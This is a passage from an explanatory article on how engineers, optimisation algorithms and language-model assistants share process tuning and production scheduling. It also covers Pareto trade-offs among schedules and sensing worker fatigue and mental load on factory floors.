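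Lam said after publication that it planned to apply the lessons to its own development work, according to the trade site Electronics360. A Materials Research Society conference abstract, MRS (2024), also presents the simulator as a way to measure how valuable experience is relative to education and how well training works.

### Algorithms that start with knowledge

The algorithms in the Lam game lost because they started with no knowledge of etching and had to buy experiments to learn about it. Kanarik and colleagues predicted that built-in knowledge would let experts hand over to algorithms earlier, and might even let algorithms compete with the expert-first strategy. Researchers have since tried several ways to supply this knowledge.

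One approach is to train the algorithm on an inexpensive copy of the machine first. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) built an emulator, a neural network that imitates the etching machine, and used it to train a small network that works backwards from a desired result to a recipe. They then corrected the small network on the machine, which in the experiments was also a simulation. The small network met the six etching targets of the Lam game after 5 iterations, compared with at least 20 for the expert-first method and 84 for a senior engineer. One of the researchers works at Lam.

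The comparison makes the new method look better than it is. The 20 and the 84 come from the earlier study and its simulator. The 5 doesn't include the data needed to build the emulator, which a plant without old records would have to buy at $1,000 a wafer. The winning recipe's methane flow was 11.6, while the senior engineers had searched no higher than 5 and the junior ones no higher than 8. If that recipe works on a real machine, an expert's range can exclude good recipes as well as bad ones.

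Large language models bring a different kind of knowledge, drawn from their training text. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) had models choose experiments from six published sets of chemical reactions whose outcomes chemists had already measured. The language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single objective. Their lead was largest where fewer than 5% of the conditions worked well, which is the situation in which the Lam algorithms failed. But because the data came from the literature, the models may have seen some of the results in training. The researchers still recommend Bayesian optimisation for problems with several objectives, unfamiliar chemistry or continuous settings, which make up most of an etching recipe.

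*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result for language models in chip lithography, the step that prints patterns on a wafer. A language model adjusts the recipe that corrects the printing mask. It can change the global settings, write a new rule for one troublesome pattern or run a trial to test a hypothesis. It had ten trials on each of 20 layouts, which a commercial tool simulated. On one layer of the chip, the average worst printing error fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres, compared with 17.9 for Bayesian optimisation. On the other layer, it fell from 22.1 to 15.7 nanometres, compared with 21.8 for Bayesian optimisation.

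Much of that gap arises because Bayesian optimisation could only tune settings that somebody had listed beforehand, whereas the language model could add rules outside the original solution space. That freedom alone doesn't explain the result, because six other language-model agents with the same freedom and the same number of trials did no better than 16.5 and 17.8. Li and colleagues ran each layout only once.

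A language model can get stuck when the knowledge in its training text doesn't apply. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simulated reactor with invented chemicals and asked them to work out how the chemicals behaved. In one set-up, a reaction needed more heat and a much longer dose than usual. All the agents settled on a poor process with very slow growth, and doubling their time didn't help. The researchers then added one sentence giving the typical weight of a single layer of material, which an engineer would have known. Of three further runs, one found the full process, one found a different kind of growth and mislabelled it, and one stayed stuck.

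The strongest evidence that a model can choose experiments from the beginning comes from AI research, not manufacturing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model or the expert designed each experiment and interpreted the result, and the same coding agent did the programming for both. The best expert attempt on each task used 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead is statistically significant but its size is uncertain. An average model run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

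This result weakens the idea that people are the natural choice to start a search. It may not carry over to an etching machine, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that gave quick feedback and were easy to check. Another reason is that much of what is known about AI research is public, while much of what process engineers know has probably never left their companies. A plant that wants to use a language model this way would probably have to supply its own records, limits and reference values.

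### The algorithm first and the engineer last

The opposite order has also worked on a real machine. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, looked for a way to cut finished wafers into separate chips with three passes of a laser. They had to set 11 parameters to balance speed, strength and cut quality while avoiding cracks and chipped edges. Experts set the weights of the objectives before the search began. During the search, a technician ran the machine and took the measurements. The search took about three weeks and used four wafers, roughly what an engineer would need.

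| Recipe for production wafers | Wafers per hour | Met the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe from the database | 3.70 | No, chipping in half the cuts |
| Standard recipe, refined by an engineer | 3.01 | Yes |
| Algorithm's recipe | 3.25 | Yes |
| Algorithm's recipe, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | Yes |

Refinement by an engineer raised the speed the algorithm had reached by 24%. This seems to contradict the Lam result, in which people were worst at the fine-tuning stage. But the algorithm was maximising a weighted sum of several objectives, and the engineer may have cared more about speed. The search had also already found a region where chipping was under control, which had been the hard part. Only one engineer did this, for one round, and nobody let the algorithm continue for the same extra effort, so the result shows that an algorithm followed by an engineer can work, but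 not that this order is better.

The evidence that the faster chips are equally strong is also weak. With 15 bending tests per side, the six comparisons leaned towards "no difference", but only one reached the usual threshold for moderate evidence.

An expert and an algorithm can share a search throughout, instead of one handing it over to the other. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, describes two ways to do this. The expert can reject any proposed trial, or the algorithm can offer a batch of promising trials from which the expert picks one. Both let the engineer use knowledge that is hard to write down, but they also let the engineer's habits affect which trials are run. Some of the laser settings that worked best contradicted the engineers' rules of thumb, and an engineer with a veto might have rejected them.

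### A rule that a person could follow

An algorithm's search usually produces a recipe and a table of trials. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026), Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues at the Japanese telecoms company NTT also tried to derive a rule from the trials. They deposited thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics, by sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a block of material and onto a wafer. The search varied temperature, power, argon flow and oxygen flow to minimize the Urbach energy, a measure of disorder that a computer can calculate from the light passing through the film. The best earlier result for a sputtered film was 280 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt).

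The researchers chose the first seven runs, a temperature sweep. Bayesian optimisation chose the next 59 and the equipment carried them out, while a person only loaded wafers and moved finished films to the optical instrument. Run 56 reached 182 meV.

The researchers then fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to the 66 results and examined how its predictions changed with each setting. Most of the pattern was a simple sum:

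disorder ≈ effect of temperature + effect of power + effect of argon + effect of oxygen + a joint effect of temperature and oxygen

When effects simply add up, a person can tune one setting at a time, because the best power, for example, is the same at any temperature. Temperature and oxygen flow have a joint effect, so the best oxygen flow depends on the temperature. The rule was therefore to tune temperature, power, argon and oxygen in turn, then search temperature and oxygen together.

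An experimenter followed the rule without optimisation software. After 58 runs of tuning one parameter at a time, the film's disorder was 183 meV, practically equal to the 184 meV from a repeat of the algorithm's best recipe. The joint search then raised the temperature from 512 to 562 °C and the oxygen flow from 0.7 to 1.0, and reduced the disorder to 163 meV at run 85.

| | Algorithm | Person with the rule |
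|---|---|---|
| Runs to reach 182 meV or lower | 56 | 65 |
| Runs per working day | 7 to 8 | About 3 |
| Working days to get there | About 8 | About 22 |
| Best result | 182 meV | 163 meV |

The equipment saved time mainly by working faster, and needing fewer runs contributed little. The 22 days are calculated from the usual pace of manual work. The person's lower final value doesn't prove that people search better, because the person had 85 runs and the algorithm stopped after 66.

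The rule's own contribution is harder to judge because nobody did the same search by hand without it. Engineers tend to change one thing at a time anyway, and in the Lam game, 95% of their recipes changed only one or two settings. The rule added the information that this habit is safe for gallium oxide, apart from one pair of settings, and an engineer could hardly have been sure of that beforehand.

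The rule at first had modest statistical support. The random forest fitted its own 66 results well, but explained only about 43% of the variation in results that the researchers had held back. This rose to 65% when they enlarged the data to 215 runs, including the person's runs and 63 spread evenly over the untested areas. Temperature and oxygen remained the only pair with a strong joint effect. The researchers don't present the rule as an explanation of the physics. Its numbers apply to their machine, but its form may be a reasonable starting guess for other oxide films.

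### Recipes that nobody can explain

Kanarik and colleagues expected engineers to find the algorithms hard to work with, even where the algorithms saved money. An engineer changes one or two settings at a time so that any change in the result has an obvious cause. The algorithms changed many settings at once, without explanation. They ran single trials where an engineer would have run four, which looks wasteful in a laboratory, and some of their exploratory trials made the results worse. An engineer watching this will want to intervene.

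Stepping in with one extra batch of four recipes adds $5,000, nearly 10% of the $52,000 median. Agreeing on a budget beforehand makes it easier to leave the algorithm alone. If the engineer expects to need 40 more recipes, at a cost of $50,000, the algorithm can run 25 single trials for the same amount. Nobody intervenes before that budget is spent unless a trial would break a safety limit. Once it is spent, the engineer takes over the search again.

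The engineers' reluctance is partly practical, though. Someone who knows why a recipe works can repair it when a gas supplier changes or a part wears out, and can adapt it to the next product, without paying for another search. The explanation is therefore worth money, but the cost of reaching one target doesn't include that value.

Language models can give reasons for their trials, as they did for each suggestion in the chemistry tests, but a plausible reason can accompany a wrong action, as with the agent that reversed the conveyor. Notes that an engineer can check are more useful. In the lithography system, each note records what changed, under which conditions, and which trials support or contradict the conclusion. Each suggested experiment comes with a result that would prove the suggestion wrong. Updating the notes also improved the search on one layer, where the average worst error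 was 5.4 nanometres, compared with 8.1 when the notes were frozen. On the other layer the difference was small.

The gallium-oxide researchers used a more demanding check, which other plants could copy. They gave a person the rule, removed the algorithm and measured how close the person came.

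## Choosing among production schedules

A recipe sets how a machine makes a part, while a production schedule sets which machine makes it, when the work starts and, in many plants, who does it. In the basic scheduling problem, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define it in *DScheLLM*, each job consists of steps in a fixed order, and each machine handles one step at a time.

The order of jobs matters even when there are only two. Suppose a bracket needs 3 hours of milling and then 2 of engraving, while a name plate needs 1 hour of milling and then 4 of engraving. If the bracket goes first, the engraver finishes it at hour 5. The plate leaves the mill at hour 4, waits an hour for the engraver and is ready at hour 9. If the plate goes first, it is ready at hour 5 and the bracket at hour 7. Putting the plate first therefore cuts the **makespan**, the time until the last job ends, from 9 hours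 to 7.

The number of possible schedules grows very fast with the number of jobs. In *APEX*, Grumbach and Görlitz (2026) tested their planning software on an invented factory with six jobs of two steps each and two machines for each step. There are 5,040 ways to divide six jobs between two machines and put them in order. The second step has just as many, so there are more than 25 million possible schedules. A seventh job would raise the number to 1.6 billion.

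No known method quickly finds the best schedule for every large problem, so planning software usually looks for a good one within a time limit. On public test problems with up to 1,000 steps, most of APEX's search methods took between 15 and 70 seconds on average, which is short enough for a planner to wait. The software judges how good a schedule is by its score on a formula, which someone has to choose.

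### Three schedules and no best one

A schedule with a short makespan can give one worker all the heavy jobs in a row. Suppose the software finds three schedules for the same orders, and the plant rates the peak load on any worker from 0 to 10.

| Schedule | Makespan (hours) | Peak worker load |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 44 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 4 |

None of the three schedules beats another on both measures, so all three lie on the **Pareto front**, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. A schedule with 46 hours and a load of 9 would not, because B is faster and has a lower load. Software can discard such a schedule without asking anybody, but choosing among A, B and C takes a judgement about how much extra strain is acceptable to save an hour.

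A common way to express that judgement is a weighted sum, like the formula that awarded orders to milling machines, in which the option with the lowest total is chosen. A slider might let the planner give load more weight and hours less.

| Weight on hours | Weight on load | A | B | C | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 160 | 164 | 166 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 170 | 172 | 170 | A and C |
| 3 | 6 | 180 | 180 | 174 | C |

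The slider jumps from schedule A to schedule C and never selects B, because no weighting of time against load makes B better than both. B takes 4 hours longer than A and saves 2 points of load, so it beats A only if a point of load counts for more than 2 hours. B is 6 hours faster than C but adds 4 points of load, so it beats C only if a point counts for less than 1.5 hours.

B misses by only 40 minutes. Some setting of the slider would select it if it took less than 43 hours and 20 minutes. Weighted sums usually reach only part of the Pareto front (Ceyhan, 2026, *ParetoChat*). Schedules are prone to such gaps because a job goes to one worker or another and can't be divided between them.

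B can be worth having even though a mix of A and C does slightly better on average. Running A in two weeks out of three and C in the third would average 43 hours and 20 minutes with a load of 8. Averaging makes sense for costs, which add up over the weeks, but not for a peak load, because a worker's back still has to take the load of 10 in the weeks that run A.

The planner can get B by limiting the load to 8 and asking for the shortest makespan. This excludes A, and B is six hours shorter than C. Any limit from 8 up to just under 10 gives the same result. This method also has a weakness, because lowering the limit from 8 to 7.9 would make the software switch to C and add six hours to the week. A planner should therefore try a slightly higher and a slightly lower limit before committing to a schedule.

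### What each way of steering asks of a planner

A planner can set the weights before the search, choose from the finished front, or steer the search step by step.

| Way of steering | What the planner supplies | When she sees real schedules | Can she reach B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set beforehand | How many hours a point of load is worth | After the search | No |
| Choice from the front | Time to compare the options | Once, at the end | Yes, if the software shows it |
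| Limits and what-if questions | A reaction to each schedule | In every round | Yes |

Setting weights in advance takes the least time but requires the most foresight. *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for a car-parts plant that lets the user pick the weights from a menu. One option counts only the makespan, another only lateness, and a third counts a minute of either equally. Car-industry experts who tried it complained that the schedules were too dense, because parts finished long before their delivery date take up storage space. The formula penalised late parts but not early ones. It also didn't penalise odd gaps, so in one example a job could start up to a day later without changing the score. The experts noticed these faults as soon as they saw schedules, but someone setting weights has to anticipate them.

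Choosing from the front requires no weights and works well with three schedules, but fronts can be very large. Ceyhan tested puzzles rather than schedules. In one kind, where the task is to choose which items to pack within a weight limit, the front had an average of 162 solutions with two objectives and 4,928 with three. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) adds that charts of one measure against another stop being useful when there are more than a few measures. Software can show the planner ten well-spread examples instead, but whether she sees B then depends on the rule that picks the ten.

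Step-by-step steering methods differ in the kind of answer the planner gives. In the NIMBUS method, the planner looks at one schedule and says what should happen to each objective: improve, improve up to a point, stay the same, get worse if necessary, or change freely. Starting from A, she could ask for the load to fall to 8 and let the makespan grow, which leads to B.

In reference-point methods, the planner names a target, even an impossible one, and the software finds the schedule that comes closest. Suppose she asks for 42 hours and a load of 6. One simple rule expresses each miss as a share of that measure's range on the Pareto front (10 hours and 6 points of load) and judges each schedule by the larger share.

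| Schedule | Hours over target | Load over target | Worse miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| B | 2 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| C | 8 of 10 | none | 80% |

Ceyhan notes that people often find targets easier to interpret than abstract weights, and target-based methods can reach the whole Pareto front.

Steering takes attention, because the planner has to judge a new proposal in every round and remember the earlier ones. She may also stop at the first proposal that seems acceptable. The effort is worthwhile when priorities change from week to week. If orders are much the same every day, she can steer carefully once, save the limits that led to a good schedule and reuse them until something changes.

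### Language models as scheduling assistants

Planners think in terms such as "the Friday truck" and "don't wear out the night shift", which language models can translate into limits and targets. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested how much the conversation itself helps, using a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco. Each of ten schools had to be given one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. Language models played parents, principals and officials, each with a hidden utility function that let the researchers score every result.

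The assistant found the simulated person's best schedule 17% of the time when that person sent a single message meant to contain everything relevant, and 65% of the time when the two could go back and forth. The simulated people had fixed preferences and unlimited patience, so the 65% is probably optimistic for a busy planner. But the comparison supports giving planners a second and third try instead of a longer form.

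Ceyhan, who works at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, built an assistant of this kind. In one session, a user asked for a balance between cost and delivery time and got a cost of 9,000 and a time of 36 minutes. He then asked for about 30 minutes, but the fastest option the software could find took 34 minutes and cost 25,000. He said this was too expensive and asked for something in between. The software searched between the two earlier results and found 35 minutes for 14,000, without the user ever having to specify weights for cost and time.

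Ceyhan also compared the assistant with NIMBUS and a reference-point method, again using a language model to simulate the user. On three-objective problems with a curved hidden preference, the assistant's final solution fell short of the best by 3.3% of the range between the best and worst Pareto solutions, compared with 0.7% for the reference-point method. But the simulated user judged about 7 solutions with the assistant and 25 with the reference-point method. In a test with a simpler hidden preference, telling the simulated user to continue for at least 15 rounds increased the number of searches that reached the best solution from 1 out of 30 to 9 out of 30.

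When Ceyhan tried the assistant on past courier assignments, it misread some requests, and he concludes that users should be able to see and correct the numbers behind each result. In a factory, the screen could show "load at most 8" next to the planner's remark about the night shift. She could correct that line in seconds, but she might never notice the misunderstanding in a finished schedule.

Most of these assistants leave the calculation to ordinary software. *ReflecSched* (2025) gives three reasons. Language models that build schedules directly lose track of basic data such as processing times as the prompt gets longer, apply experts' rules unreliably, and make choices that look good at first but cause bottlenecks later. The models it studied are no longer current, but hard constraints, such as one job at a time on each machine, still belong in a separate program. Zhang and colleagues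 trained a model that rewrites the schedule itself after a small disruption, but after a large one only describes the new problem for a conventional solver. The training cases had two to six jobs, far fewer than a real shop has.

APEX separates the two roles completely. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turns the planner's request into changes to the model of the factory and explains the result. A separate core builds the schedules and checks them. Grumbach and Görlitz gave the agent eight requests, three times each, starting from a schedule of 80 minutes with a production cost of 30 units. These are some of the results:

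| Request | Makespan | Production cost |
|---|---|---|
| One machine is out for the first 40 minutes | 105 minutes | 30 |
| Start one step on a given machine at minute 60 | 140 minutes | 30 |
| Minimise cost first, then makespan | 150 minutes | 12 |
| What if another machine is out for the first hour? | 95 minutes | 27 |

In all 24 sessions, a checking program confirmed that the agent had made only the requested change and ended with a valid schedule. Half of the sessions took less than 45 seconds.

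In a further test, the agent had to write code for two features the core lacked: an objective that penalises long delays more heavily than short ones, and a hard constraint that spreads a harmful exposure evenly over the workplaces. It submitted three pieces of code for each, and all six passed the checks without changes to the core. A seventh attempt ran out of time. The constraint took about four minutes to write, so a rule that protects workers no longer has to wait for the software supplier's next release.

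These tests leave out most of the difficulties planners face. The researchers knew the eight requests when they wrote the agent's instructions, and the requests were precise and didn't conflict. The factory had six jobs, and no planner took part. Even if the 24 sessions had been independent trials, 24 successes would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 12%. The checks also compared the agent's work with a written specification, which doesn't exist for a vague remark on a shop floor. Grumbach and Görlitz therefore propose two approvals, one for releasing a schedule and another for changing the rules that produce schedules. The second matters more, because a misunderstood rule affects every later plan.

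Grumbach and Görlitz summarise a 2026 preprint by Ye, May, Váncza and Li, *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Objective Manufacturing Scheduling Optimization with LLM Agents*. As they describe it, agents interpret preferences stated in plain language, a genetic search produces schedules by recombining and altering earlier ones, and the agents explain the alternatives on the Pareto front. The planner still chooses from a front, but she can ask what she would give up by choosing schedule B. The explanation has to come from the computed figures, because a fluent account of a trade-off can be wrong, like the conveyor agent's plausible reason for running the belt backwards.

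### A plan that lagged the shop floor

An assistant can answer every request correctly and still produce a useless schedule if its information about the factory is out of date. Grumbach and Görlitz cite a Swedish manufacturer in the energy sector. The company makes many different large components on shared machines, and rework often sends parts back through the shop. Four planners managed about a thousand orders. The company introduced advanced planning and scheduling software, which calculates a detailed plan from orders, capacities and deadlines.

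One company's scheduling software updated its plan once a day, but production changed several times a day. Employees repeatedly overrode the plan, using their own experience to move urgent orders forward. The company eventually removed the software and returned to boards on which people move operations by hand. The slow updates were only one cause. Some employees liked the software and thought it would have worked if everybody had followed it, while others found it hard to accept a system that showed how far behind the company was.

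An override makes the plan more out of date for everybody else. If a supervisor moves an urgent order to the mill at ten o'clock, the engraver's list still shows the old order arriving at noon, and nothing corrects the list until the next day. The engraver has to improvise, which makes the plan wrong for the next machine. After a few days of this, ignoring the plan is the sensible choice, even for people who trusted it at first. Whether or not overrides improve the results, frequent ones are a useful warning that the plan and the shop no longer match.

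Before buying anything, a plant can estimate how quickly its schedule will go out of date by counting the breakdowns, late deliveries and rework orders in a shift. If there are six in eight hours, the first comes after a little more than an hour on average, so a plan that software updates once a day is wrong for most of the day. The plant then needs more frequent data or a looser plan.

Kjellsdotter Ivert, in *Shop floor characteristics influencing the use of advanced planning and scheduling systems*, found support for the looser plan in a study of three companies. When people used the dispatch list, which gives the order of jobs at each machine, as a guideline rather than a rule, the software needed less accurate data. But the calculated makespan is then no longer reliable. With the bracket and the name plate, a single swap at the mill changed the makespan by two hours.

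Grumbach and Görlitz propose a further safeguard for plans that do have to be exact. When a planner releases a schedule, software would check that the factory is still in the state the schedule assumed before passing the schedule on to production. They have not built this link yet, and APEX works on a snapshot of the factory.

Some information will never reach the software in time, such as a supplier's phone call telling the planner that a delivery will be two days late. The planner can also change the problem itself by persuading a customer to accept a later date. *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that planning therefore requires both people, who are flexible and can negotiate, and systems that can handle many items and machines at once. In the paper's ideal system, the software takes input from the planner and makes recommendations, and the planner makes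 the final decision. Research has paid little attention to this exchange. Of the 59,404 articles on production planning found in the paper's search, only 856 dealt with the role of people.

### Workers in the schedule

The choice among A, B and C also affects the workers who carry out the schedule. Nasuta and colleagues tried to include workers' interests in a system that first assigns orders to production lines and then assigns workers to the lines. Availability and medical clearance are hard constraints. Among the permitted assignments, the system favours those with high scores for the worker's preference (taken from a questionnaire), experience on the line, and "resilience", which is measured with wearable sensors and is higher when the work strains the worker less.

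It also scores the fairness of the whole schedule. The system averages the preference scores of the tasks each worker received, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates

fairness = 1 − 4 × variance of the workers' averages

If one worker's average is 0.9 and another's is 0.3, the variance is 0.09 and the fairness score is 0.64. If both averages are 0.3, the score is 1, although both workers dislike their tasks. The formula measures only equality, so a designer has to reward high preferences separately. Two of the four options in the worker-assignment menu favour experience or low strain and give preference no weight of its own, so they don't penalise a schedule that leaves workers equally unhappy.

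The planner's choice of option affected workers more than the choice of algorithm. With the simplest of the three algorithms tested, moving from the balanced option to the low-strain option raised the average strain score from 0.40 to 0.47, but lowered average preference from 0.57 to 0.42 and average experience from 0.52 to 0.39. The two more elaborate algorithms also reached a strain score of 0.47. The comparison of the algorithms includes these three averages but not the fairness score.

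Ten experts from the car industry rated the system in 16 sessions with simulated planning weeks. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the line schedules an average of 8.03 and the worker assignments 8.47. Nasuta and colleagues place these ratings between "good" and "excellent" on the System Usability Scale, a standard measure of how easy people find a system to use. The experts objected that the software moved workers between lines during a shift and assigned them to machines during tool changes, which specialists carry out. The ratings show that the experts found the output sensible, but not that the schedules were better than a human planner's or that the workers would have found them fair.

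The two-step design also limits what workers' interests can affect. Nasuta and colleagues separated the steps because solving them together often produced no usable schedule in a reasonable time. The first step fixes what each line makes and when, before the system considers preferences and strain. With the three schedules above, minimising the makespan in the first step would lead to A, and the second step could change only who carries the load of 10. A plant could avoid this limit by generating several schedules in the first step and comparing them after assigning the workers.

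The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) finds that most scheduling models reduce fatigue, learning and physical strain to fixed limits or averages, and treat workers as constraints rather than decision-makers. The review *Human-aware scheduling for sustainable manufacturing* also finds that most current systems rely on static models. The fairness study improves on this by using each worker's own scores. But the workers only supply the data, through a questionnaire and a sensor, and the planner chooses what counts. Replacing the fixed scores with live fatigue data would make the model more accurate without giving the workers any more say. Nasuta and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 review which found that scheduling models sometimes considered skills and variety but often overlooked autonomy.

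The school timetables suggest that whether people accept a schedule can depend on whether they had a say in it. According to Drossman and colleagues, an earlier plan for new start times in Boston, also based on optimisation, failed because the people affected felt excluded. In San Francisco, principals, parents and officials used the researchers' interactive tools to explore the trade-offs and settle on a schedule. A factory differs from a school district, not least because its management can impose a schedule. But workers who think a schedule is unfair can still ignore it, as the employees in Sweden did.

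One practical way to share the decision is for the people on the line, or their works council, to set the highest acceptable load and for the planner to look for the shortest schedule within it. If they choose 8, the result is B, and everybody can see that it takes four hours longer than A. A manager who thinks four hours is too long can argue for a higher limit, and the workers can ask for something in return.

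## Adapting work to the state of the worker

A schedule fixes a worker's tasks before the shift begins, but she may become more or less tired than expected during it. Some researchers therefore propose that machines should sense a worker's fatigue, physical strain or mental load as she works and adjust her tasks, the pace or a robot's behaviour.

Lara Pereira, Luís Ferreira and João Ruivo Paulo describe a complete system of this kind in their September 2026 survey, *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, with four layers called sense, decide, explain and feedback.

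### One shift in four layers

Suppose a worker fits door panels beside a robot arm from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. A sensor on her chest records her heart rate and skin temperature, and a camera tracks the angles of her back and shoulders. Every five minutes, software uses these readings to estimate her fatigue on a scale from 0 to 10. At 10:15 a.m. the estimate rises from 5 to 7, the plant's limit.

A planning program now searches for a way to adjust the work. The robot could do the lifting for half an hour, she could trade places with a colleague, the line could slow down, or her break could come early. Trading places gives the colleague the heavy panels, and slowing the line delays orders, so the options form a Pareto front, as the planner's schedules do. Suppose the program assigns the lifting to the robot.

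The system then has to explain its decisions to the worker. Fatigue models often come with an analysis of which inputs, such as maximum heart rate, mattered most, but this helps a data scientist more than a worker handling door panels. A useful message would tell her that she has been lifting above shoulder height for 40 minutes and that the robot can take the next 20 panels. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo want explanations that people can act on, such as an instruction to lower the bench.

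Finally, the worker refuses the change and asks for a longer lunch break instead. Her heart may be beating fast because she has just hurried back from the other end of the hall. The program should leave the panels with her and record the heart-rate reading as doubtful, so that later estimates for her improve. She is in the loop because the survey's design lets her refuse a change before it takes effect.

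### What sensors can tell about physical fatigue

Safety specialists have long scored working postures by eye, using checklists such as RULA (upper limbs) and REBA (whole body). This takes a trained assessor and cannot run all day. Camera systems can now calculate similar scores without any equipment on the worker's body. But researchers have mostly tested these systems under controlled conditions, whereas factories have blocked views, changing light and people who move about. The tests also tend to check the accuracy of the joint angles more often than that of the risk score.

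Fatigue is harder to measure than posture because it has no agreed bodily marker. *Wearable network for multilevel physical fatigue prediction in manufacturing workers* (Mohapatra, Aravind and colleagues, 2024), the survey's leading example of fatigue sensing, reports a study of 43 people in a laboratory at Northwestern University. Most were university students, and the average age was just under 25. The survey wrongly describes them as workers in a real manufacturing environment.

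Participants simulated two factory jobs, laying composite sheets and tying wire harnesses, for about an hour each. They wore weighted vests and wrist weights to imitate the fatigue of a full shift. Six soft sensors on the skin recorded heart signals, temperature and movement, and the participants regularly rated their own fatigue from 0 to 10. A machine-learning model then learned to predict those ratings.

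The model's predictions missed by 2.27 points on average. The typical error was larger for people who were not in its training data, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If those errors follow a bell curve, an alarm set at 7 would go off in about 24% of readings for a worker who would rate herself 5, and would fail to go off in about 36% for one who would rate herself 8. Averaging an hour's readings reduces errors that vary from reading to reading, but not a consistent error for a particular worker, which would last all shift.

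Mohapatra and colleagues biased the model towards overestimating fatigue because they considered missing a tired worker worse than a false alarm. The share of predictions below the person's own rating dropped from 71% to 38%. A plant that copies this choice should expect more interruptions for workers who feel fine.

The researchers report that the model was about 21% more accurate for people whose data it had trained on. For new people, the final model's average error rose from 2.07 to 2.45 points on the sheet-laying task but hardly changed on the wiring task (2.28 to 2.29). The new people, like those in the training data, were mostly students, so the error could rise more for a 55-year-old with thirty years on the line.

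In small trials in two factories, researchers lost a quarter of their data because of sweat and loose sensors. Some workers were also reluctant to report high fatigue, and the researchers suspect they feared attention from management. A model trained on such answers would underestimate how tired workers are.

Results are better in simulation. *Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing* (Urrea, 2026) reports 89.3% accuracy in sorting fatigue into three states, but the operators were simulated. Muscle sensors added 7 percentage points of accuracy, and three facts about the situation that need no sensor added 5. This is worth testing on real people, because if it holds, a plant could get much of the benefit without attaching sensors to workers.

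### What sensors can tell about mental load

Mental load is the effort a task demands of attention and memory, and nobody can observe it directly. The usual way to measure it is a questionnaire, which interrupts the work and relies on what the worker remembers. Error counts and completion times are easier to collect, but a worker can be slow for other reasons, such as a badly fitting part.

Brain measurements reflect mental load more directly. EEG records electrical activity through the scalp, and fNIRS uses light to follow blood oxygen in the brain. Both need special headgear, and movement disturbs the signal. The review *Human-centered industry 5.0 technologies for occupational risk reduction* reports a study that combined the two and classified mental load correctly 77.8% of the time. Heart-rate variability and the skin's electrical conductance are easier to record on a shop floor, but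 heat and physical effort also affect them.

Even an accurate reading of a worker's cognitive load can be hard to interpret. *Fuzzy-Based Sensor Fusion for Cognitive Load Assessment in Inclusive Manufacturing Strategies* describes an assembly experiment in which some participants worked with simulated dyslexia. On the easy tasks, the control group unexpectedly showed a higher load than the group with simulated dyslexia. The researchers suggest that the control group was working harder to keep up its performance. If so, a machine that responded to high load by taking over work would have taken it from people who were only making more effort.

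Cameras can monitor workers without requiring them to wear sensors. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) estimates mental load during assembly with a robot from where the worker directs her attention and how much she hesitates. However, she may hesitate because the robot confuses her or because she has spotted a scratch. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo hope that small losses in movement quality will reveal mental load, but their example is a study of dance movements, and nobody has validated the idea in a factory. They also cite a 2025 review that found no reliable method that works across workplaces.

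### Fatigue models in task allocation

Planning software that considers fatigue often uses a formula in place of a measurement, such as one in which fatigue rises quickly at first and then levels off:

fatigue after *t* hours = 1 − e^(−*kt*)

With *k* at 0.3, fatigue reaches 0.45 after two hours and 0.70 after four. The model gives the same values to everyone with the same *k*, regardless of how they slept. Some researchers fit the model to the individual. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes one method that assigns rest by age, body weight and gender. This is only loosely personal, because a fit 60-year-old gets the same rest as an average 60-year-old of the same weight and gender.

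Even with a good fatigue model, planners must choose whose fatigue to reduce. The same review describes a method that can minimise the fatigue of either the whole team or one person, and notes that somebody has to decide what allocation is fair. Suppose there are two heavy jobs, each of which adds 2 points of fatigue for worker A or 3 for worker B. Giving both to A produces the lowest total fatigue, 4 points against 5, but giving them one each produces the lowest peak for any one worker, 3 points against 4. A planner who minimises the total will therefore keep giving all the heavy work to the strongest worker.

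### Has anybody built the whole loop?

Based on a core of 39 papers, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo found no publicly documented and validated system that combines live sensing, scheduling decisions and workers' feedback.

Several systems adapt work to live data from the worker's body, but they act within one cell and don't change the plant's schedule. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that measures muscle signals from its partner's shoulder and takes on more of the effort as the muscle tires. It also describes cells that hand tasks to the robot when a worker's fatigue passes a safe limit and return them once the worker has recovered.

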